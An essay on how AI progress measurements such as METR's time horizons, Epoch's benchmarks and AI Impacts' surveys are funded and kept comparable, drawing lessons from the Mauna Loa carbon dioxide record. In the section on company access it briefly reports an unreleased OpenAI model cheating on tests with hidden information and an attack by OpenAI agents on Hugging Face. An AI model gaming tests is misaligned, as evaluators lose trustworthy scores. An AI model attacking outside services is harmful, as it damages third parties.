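AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about when they expect AI to reach human-level abilities and how good or bad the results might be. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each survey: 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It calls the 2024 survey the largest at the time, but by its own figures the 2023 survey had many more respondents. Grace has led all four surveys. AI Impacts' sources of funding are unclear.

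The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The institute plans to continue the series for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

This series has the clearest published funding terms. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, or about $130 per expert per month, including the cost of running the survey. The grant is a year shorter than the planned series, but Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records two more grants to the institute in February 2025, worth $10.08 million over three years. These cover all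 the institute's forecasting work, including work on the risk of human extinction, so they are not reserved for the panel. If the three years began with the award, this support will end in early 2028.

The foundation made the panel grant from its program on risks from advanced AI and the larger grants from its forecasting program. If one program changes its priorities, a grantee can still apply to the other, but having two programs would offer little protection if the whole foundation lost interest.

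### Government institutes

The British and American governments also measure AI themselves. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, formerly the National Bureau of Standards.

Governments can fund such work for decades, but they also change what they want from it. Both institutes began with "safety" in their names and lost the word in 2025, as their governments put more weight on security and, in the American case, on innovation. A new name need not interrupt any measurement, but it does suggest that a series inside either institute could lose support if ministers or officials decided that other work was more urgent, as the carbon dioxide record did at the Weather Bureau in 1963.

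Governments also pay the independent bodies. The UK institute is one of METR's funders, and the European Union's AI Office has a technical assistance contract with METR that provides a small part of METR's income. Epoch has consulted for the AI Office and for Britain's technology department. These contracts slightly broaden the two organizations' sources of income, but they are for advice, so they would not necessarily pay for updating a series of measurements.

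### Series that stopped or came late

Some well-known AI measurements have ended for reasons other than money. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025 after about two years. The leaderboard compared freely available language models on a fixed set of tests. Its managers said the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that the ranking could encourage developers to work on the wrong things. More money could have paid for a replacement, but it would not have made the old scores useful again.

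Papers with Code closed a few months later. Researchers had used the site to record the best results on thousands of tests, with links to the papers and software behind them. Its owner, Meta, could easily have afforded to keep it open, but seems to have closed it because it lost interest. A rich sponsor therefore offers little security if the measurement is a minor part of its business.

The AI Impacts survey has had a different problem. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but six years passed before the second survey. Grace ran a survey every year from 2022 to 2024, but the results of the last one, sent to researchers in December 2024, did not appear until September 2026.

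People wanted those results in the meantime. In July 2025 a forum user asked for surveys from 2024 or 2025 because two earlier ones were a few years old (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Grace replied that her 2024 results should be out soon. At the end of October her FAQ still listed them as "coming soon", and they took almost another year to appear.

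It is unclear whether the delay came from a shortage of money, a shortage of staff time or something else, so it is not good evidence of a funding failure. But it does show how vulnerable a series can be when one person leads every round. At METR, too, a shortage of people has recently been a greater constraint than a shortage of money.

A late survey harms the series less than a missing one. The answers still describe what researchers believed in December 2024, and historians can compare them with those from 2023. But by the time they were published, they had lost much of their value to anyone making decisions. Business Standard reports that METR found the length of tasks AI can complete doubling about every seven months over six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which fits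 faster recent progress. Over the 21 months between the survey and its publication, that length would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and about 38-fold at the faster one. Researchers who had seen that growth might well have answered differently.

### One foundation behind several series

Coefficient Giving supports Epoch, the Forecasting Research Institute and, apparently on a smaller scale, the AI Index. If it stopped funding them, Epoch would lose almost all its donations, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel would lose its founding sponsor, and the AI Index would lose one supporter directly and perhaps some of its data. METR appears safer, but it shares at least two of Epoch's smaller donors, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its funding is not completely separate from Epoch's.

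There are good reasons to accept this concentration for now. A foundation that knows the subject can decide quickly and give large sums for several years. It can also pay for upkeep that a research agency would call routine. Before Open Philanthropy's first grant to Epoch, few other sponsors, if any, were offering to pay for a public database of AI models. Refusing the money in order to have a more diverse set of funders might have meant having no database.

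The danger grows with the size of the grants. In 2022, another donor might have replaced $1.96 million without much trouble. The October 2026 award is more than ten times as large as all of Epoch's donations from everyone else combined, counting only those with published amounts. If Epoch uses the award to hire people, a later refusal would do far more damage than one in 2022 would have done. Epoch would be safer if it stayed smaller and spread the same money over more years, though it would also measure less.

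### What do the AI companies provide?

Donations at least keep the measurers from depending on the companies they measure. METR has gone furthest to avoid that dependence. It has not accepted money from AI companies, takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. The rule on employee donations is stricter than it was in 2025, when Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

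METR could afford the stricter rule because it had many other donors. It is less clear whether METR would keep the rule if it lost several of them.

But METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process, and companies normally charge by the token. Running long tasks repeatedly can use many tokens. Barnes acknowledged in 2025 that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access to models as an example. A company could withdraw the tokens without breaking a contract or announcing a budget cut.

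Donors could solve part of this problem. Coefficient Giving's $600,000 grant to Epoch for computing shows that a measuring organization can ask for computing money separately and pay for its own use. METR might prefer to spend donations on people, since its tokens are free. That is reasonable in any one year, but over time it leaves the series dependent on the companies for part of its cost.

However, funding alone does not give an evaluator access to a model that a company has not released. METR's assessments sometimes depend on such access, and the company sets the conditions. In November 2026 METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the study was heavily redacted, and readers cannot check the redacted parts. Companies can have good reasons to withhold details about security or trade secrets, and without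 Anthropic's cooperation there might have been no study at all.

The Weather Bureau had similar power over the Scripps program, but it had no stake in whether the carbon dioxide level was high or low, whereas an AI company has a stake in how capable or dangerous its model appears.

So far, access has not kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings. It reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information, and it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. These cases are good evidence that METR will criticize a company that gives it access, but they don't rule out that it has softened a report or decided not to ask for something. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies.

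### Epoch's experience with OpenAI

Epoch chose to work for the AI companies it measures. It lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic but doesn't give the amounts, so readers cannot work out how much of its income comes from the industry. It may also leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

The best-known case is FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. A company with sole access can test its models on the problems during training, while its rivals cannot. Other people also have to take the company's word that it hasn't misused them. Epoch AI concedes in *What is Epoch* that the arrangement reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models, and that Epoch made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding.

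Epoch promised to keep ownership of later tests and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing the problems or by letting any company use them for a fee. It also promised to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements on access to data. More generally, it says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes and charges at least as much as a commercial consultant, so that donors do not subsidize its clients. Any profit goes back into its work, mainly its public research.

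These rules are sensible, and the one on ownership directly addresses what went wrong, but they do not end the commercial relationship. OpenAI was again a partner in 2026, on an audit of FrontierMath's data and on software to check answers to a related set of unsolved problems. An audit can improve the test for everyone, and OpenAI has the staff and computing to help. But its involvement also means that a company has helped to examine a test used to evaluate its own models.

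Epoch's shareholdings create another conflict, because good news about AI could raise their value. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an earlier version of its donor list, discloses the shares and the company contracts under the heading "Conflict of Interest". Readers can therefore allow for the conflict, though the page does not give the size of the holdings.

### Selling measurements to the companies

LMArena, a business that ranks AI models by the preferences of people who use them, has gone much further in this direction. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million from investors, who valued it at $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. By December 2025, less than four months after this service began, its sales were running at more than $30 million a year.

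That is more per year than the largest grant Epoch has received. It might also be steadier than donations while AI companies are competing, because they want to know how their models compare and can't easily produce a credible ranking of their own products. LMArena names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models.

Those companies also appear in its rankings. LMArena responds that its method is transparent and its software is open, so outsiders can examine how it turns users' preferences into a score. This would help them find an error in the calculation, but it would help less if the company changed the method to suit its customers or dropped a public ranking because it brought in no revenue. Investors who paid for growth would have little reason to keep a comparable series going after customers had moved on.

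## Would the same arrangements keep AI trend measurements going?

The same arrangements would help, but they would have to pay for more work. A carbon dioxide program repeats one measurement, while an AI program also has to replace its tests as models become too capable for them, and link each new test to the old one while some models can still take both. Several funders or a second program would protect an AI series much as they protected the Mauna Loa record. Neither would help much if progress slowed and all the funders lost interest at once, but a reserve set aside for those years probably would.

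### One gas, many abilities

The share of carbon dioxide in a bottle of dry air does not depend on who measures it, so when Scripps and NOAA got different results for the same air, at least one of them was wrong. Charles Keeling could measure that share with his manometer without relying on anyone's earlier results.

The choice of tasks partly defines what an AI test measures. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A series built from other tasks might therefore have shown a steadier trend over the same period, and both series would have been correct.

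The units of AI tests are a problem too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, whereas one more point on an AI test may stand for a small gain in ability or a very large one. Test scores are fairly good at showing which of two models is better but much worse at showing by how much, and a claim that progress is slowing depends on the size of the difference.

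METR's time horizon seems to avoid this problem because its unit is human working time. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing time horizons with graphs that show how human time relates to difficulty for AI, especially as longer tasks are added.

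The human times are also rough. In March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody had timed, 80% of the researchers' estimates fell within a factor of 4. Timing a skilled person is METR's nearest equivalent to the manometer, but it is far less exact.

Two AI measurements can also differ widely without either containing an error. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at real tasks their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he adjusted upward, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified,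 while office work is often neither.

The carbon dioxide record is therefore a weak guide to what an AI reading means, but it does suggest that an AI series needs people who repeat a method, keep the old data and look for errors. The Mauna Loa record was useful even while its scale was several ppm too low, and an AI series with an arbitrary unit could also be useful if the unit stayed constant.

### Tests that wear out

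Keeping the unit constant is hard because AI tests reach saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's set of mathematics problems, lasted 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of it at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch declared it saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). (Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43 in June, so the two scores come from slightly different tests.)

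Reference gases can also run out of range, but much more slowly. The set that NOAA took over in 1995 went up to 520 ppm, and the air at Mauna Loa was still at about 431 ppm in April 2026.

METR tries to stay ahead of the models by adding longer tasks. In January it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In February, METR's progress report already described the larger suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

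The reason lies in how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. To find *h*, METR needs tasks shorter and longer than *h*, including many that the model fails. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

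With so few hard tasks, better results on easy ones can lower the estimated horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

METR also found a mistake in its formula, which until March 2026 penalized steep curves and so made all of them slightly too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent values by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Because the error varied with a model's strength, it changed the trend as well as the level, unlike the nearly constant nitrogen error at Mauna Loa. METR could correct it by recalculating from stored results, much as Scripps did with its old readings.

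A 20% error is still small compared with the speed of change. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 20% error equals between five and six weeks of progress, whereas the nitrogen error equaled three to five years of growth in carbon dioxide. When progress is this fast, crude measurements are good enough at least to show that it is fast.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 lets the series measure more capable models. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues call the capabilities it tests "harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Such a task will not saturate soon, but its scores depend on the people who award them. If METR's staff became stricter, the models would appear to get worse. METR could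 detect this by keeping the old submissions and having later staff rescore some of them, much as Scripps kept comparing old bottles with new ones.

### How can two scales be joined?

When METR changed its task suite in January, it kept 102 of the 170 original tasks unchanged, revised 53 and removed 15. The unchanged tasks help show whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the new tasks. This comparison works best for weaker models, because the strongest ones pass most of the old tasks.

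METR also ran older models on the new suite, but only 14 of the 33 with earlier estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed extensive changes to the software, and some had been too weak at their release to affect the trend. METR tested two models on the new tasks shortly before their makers withdrew them.

The software that runs the tests changed too, so METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. From this check, METR could conclude that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs.

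The January comparison gives 50% time horizons on both suites for seven models. The values, in minutes, predate the March correction:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
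| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 114 minutes on the old suite, and the comparison gives no new value for it. The other models make an estimate possible:

1. Choose models of roughly similar strength, here the five from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.
2. Average their ratios. Because time horizons grow by multiplication, the right average is the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five ratios multiplied together. It comes to 1.23.
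3. Multiply the old score by this factor. 114 × 1.23 gives about 140 minutes.

The same method would have given 122 minutes if only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had still been available, and 177 minutes if only GPT-5 had. Using five models reduces the uncertainty of the average factor to about 7% if their differences are independent, though any single model's factor can be further off.

The factor fails for much weaker models. It would convert the first GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 minutes to 6.6, but METR measured 3.5 on the new suite. No single factor can convert between the two suites, because the new tasks widened the gap between weaker and stronger models. From that version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledged that the quantity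 it was estimating had changed slightly, but thought the better suite justified the change.

METR had no new scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old values in the new series. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. That agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the early years because both versions use the same values for those three models.

An index such as Epoch's can link many tests at once. The usual method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. Suppose models A and B took an old test, and models B and C took a new one. B's two results show how the tests compare, so A and C can go on the same scale. The index can then drop a saturated test without ending the series.

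But each link adds some error. Five successive links with independent errors of 7% each would leave an uncertainty of about 16% between the first scale and the last. Scripps could return to the manometer whenever it doubted a chain of bottles, but an AI index has no equivalent measurement to remove the accumulated error.

### What if progress slows?

AI progress showed no sign of slowing in late 2026. METR found that scores of Anthropic's models on the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A slowdown is still worth planning for, because an arrangement that works only while its subject is in the news would not have kept the Mauna Loa record going.

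Cheap tracking could be most valuable in those years. Flat scores might mean that AI had stopped improving, but they could also mean that the tests were saturated, evaluators were using the models badly, or companies were keeping their best models private. Anyone deciding whether to invest in AI or regulate it would want to know which. An evaluator who had kept running the same tasks would have a much better chance of finding out than one who started from scratch.

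Measurement errors also matter more when change is slow. METR says its time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction. That equals four months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, and three years if it doubles every three years. The real problem is smaller, because some of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike and cancels when they are compared. Weatherhead and colleagues' formula for detecting a trend implies that, with the same noise, a trend one-eighth as steep takes four times as many years to detect.

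Tracking would cost less in slow years too, because difficult tasks would stay difficult for longer and there might be fewer notable models. METR says each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a team doing ten a year, one after another, would need at least 10 to 20 weeks.

Nobody would know in advance when the slow period would end. METR needed scores from before October 2025 to say that the pace of progress at Anthropic had almost doubled. A series that began after an acceleration would have no earlier scores to compare with the new ones.

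There is also a reasonable case for waiting. In 1964 Charles Keeling could be confident that scientists would still care about carbon dioxide in 1994, but evaluators cannot be as sure that today's programming tasks will matter in ten years. The next advance might come from a different kind of system with abilities those tasks do not cover. Several years of careful measurements showing almost no change might then be worth very little, and the money could have gone to something more urgent.

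Waiting is also less risky for AI than it was for carbon dioxide, because an evaluator can run a stored model years after its release, whereas nobody can now sample the air of spring 1964. A donor could save $700,000 a year for five years and spend the $3.5 million on a thorough retrospective study with better tests.

That plan would save the money but might lose the staff. Morgan and Keeling list knowledge, people and money as the three things a long series needs, and people who can build and check AI tests would find other work within five years. Waiting makes sense for expensive new tests, but not for data that would otherwise disappear.

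### Which data could somebody recover later?

| Data | Can someone recover them later? |
|---|---|
| Scores of models that anyone can download | Mostly, if someone keeps the models, the tasks and the software |
| Scores of models available only through a company | Only if the company keeps the model and allows access |
| Success rates on real work inside companies | Only if the company keeps its logs and releases them |
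| Human working times for the tasks | Partly, with different people |
| Forecasts and opinions of researchers | No |

The times people take to complete the tasks are easy to overlook. A future team could pay new people to attempt the old tasks, but by then most programmers may be used to working with AI and slower without it, so their times would not be comparable to those from 2025. This is an inference, since nobody has yet had to repeat METR's timings after a long gap. It suggests timing people on the longest tasks now, even before tasks of that length are needed to test any model.

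Opinions are lost completely if nobody records them at the time. Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. The figures came from informal polls and interviews, so they are poor evidence of actual productivity, but they record what people inside a leading company believed in autumn 2026, which nobody could reconstruct in 2030.

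The tasks also need protection. If a test's answers are public, a later model may have learned them in training, and its score is no longer comparable with earlier ones. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it left out the public ones, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate, but outsiders cannot easily check. An organization that closed and left its private tasks on an open server would ruin them for anyone who wanted to continue the series.

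Some data exist but may never become public, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam wants the companies to compete in openness, as he thinks OpenAI and Google have begun to do. This would cost donors nothing, but each company could stop publishing at any time, and would be most tempted to when progress was slow and its results were disappointing.

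### An endowment or a reserve?

The AI series are too new to have gone through a period of scarce funding, so we can only infer from the carbon dioxide record whether these arrangements would keep them going.

An endowment gives the best protection against funders who lose interest. An endowment paying out 4% a year would need $17.5 million to provide the $700,000 a year that the Scripps program received before 2010. To keep its value, the fund would have to earn an average of 4% a year above inflation. It would also need to hold assets other than AI shares, which might fall in the same years as donations.

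That is a modest sum by the standards of AI funding. Coefficient Giving awarded Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026. As an endowment, that award would yield about $909,000 a year indefinitely, whereas it would last about four years at the rate Epoch has recently spent the foundation's grants. But $700,000 would cover fewer than one and a half salaries at the top of METR's advertised range, so it could maintain only a small series.

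An endowment would also be a poor way to fund the measurements in years when AI improves quickly. Suppose METR asks three people to complete each new task. A 4-hour task then takes 12 hours of skilled work, and a 40-hour task takes 120. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the human time needed for each new task at the limit of the models' ability grows eightfold in a year, which no investment can match. Donors would have to pay for the new tasks, as they do now. The endowment would matter in slow years, when the donors might have left and the old tasks would still be hard enough to test new models.

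A reserve that is allowed to run out would cost less than an endowment. Ten yearly payments of $700,000, starting after one year, would need about $5.7 million if the balance earned 4%, a third of the endowment. The reserve is probably the better use of the money for AI, because few AI tests look likely to matter forever. It would also require someone to decide after ten years whether the series was still worth having, whereas the managers of an endowment could keep an obsolete test going indefinitely. The reserve's terms would have to restrict it to upkeep, because a growing organization will always find something more exciting to spend it on.

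### Funders, programs and laws

Having several funders protects a series if one of them refuses to pay, but it means more applications, more reports and more people to please. It works best when the funders have different reasons to pay. Donors who support AI measurement because they fear rapid progress might all leave if progress stopped, just as NSF, NOAA and DOE once shared a plan to merge the Scripps program. METR's donors already include some general foundations. A funder interested in jobs or education might be an even better addition, because it would care about AI's effects even if the models stopped improving. However, Morgan and Keeling warn that philanthropic organizations also tend to prefer groundbreaking work to continuing old work.

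A second, independent program would protect against the collapse of the first and might expose its errors, as Charles Keeling argued for carbon dioxide. At Mauna Loa, the second program was cheap because it shared a building with the first. Two AI programs would each have to cover the most expensive parts separately, which are creating tasks and timing people on them. If their results differed, it might only be because they measured different abilities.

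Outsiders can check METR's measurements without running a rival suite. METR publishes its data and analysis code, and Fithian's study shows what an outsider can do with them. Reanalysis can find a mistake in the statistics but not a badly written task or a wrong human time. To find those, a second group would also need access to some of METR's private tasks and money to time people on them again. Checking a sample of 30 or so tasks each year would cost far less than running a rival suite.

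A legal mandate could secure access to the models, which money cannot do. Mother Jones reports that this access now depends on company policy, although state laws, agreements with the White House and debates in Congress are slowly shaping requirements for independent audits. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access to its premises and researchers similar to that of employees. A company could end such an arrangement when the measurements became unwelcome, but would find it harder to escape a legal duty.

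But a law does not guarantee a budget. Congress gave NOAA responsibility for climate work in 1978, yet the administration has twice proposed closing the laboratory that measures carbon dioxide. A law could also mandate a specific test that saturates a year later. A narrower rule might do more good for a trend series. It could require companies to keep each major model after withdrawing it and to let approved evaluators run it for, say, ten years. Under such a rule, METR would have had a better chance of testing more of its 33 models on the new suite. Companies would have to protect the stored models from theft, and they would object to the expense and the risk to their trade secrets.

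Pairing measurement with research brings in people who look for mistakes. In the analysis that explained the March correction, METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve and found that reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Someone who only ran the tests and recorded the results would have had little reason to try them. Research also gives a funder something new to support each year, which mattered to the reviewers of Charles Keeling's grants.

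The drawback is that researchers want to improve their methods, and every improvement makes the new values a little less comparable with the old ones. They also have other work. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without time horizons, explaining that it had limited capacity and tended to prioritize evaluations used in assessing risks. A grant that paid only for evaluating every notable model would look as routine as calibration once looked to NSF. But a model that nobody tests can't be used to link the current test suite to the next one, and its maker may withdraw it before anyone has time to go back and test it.
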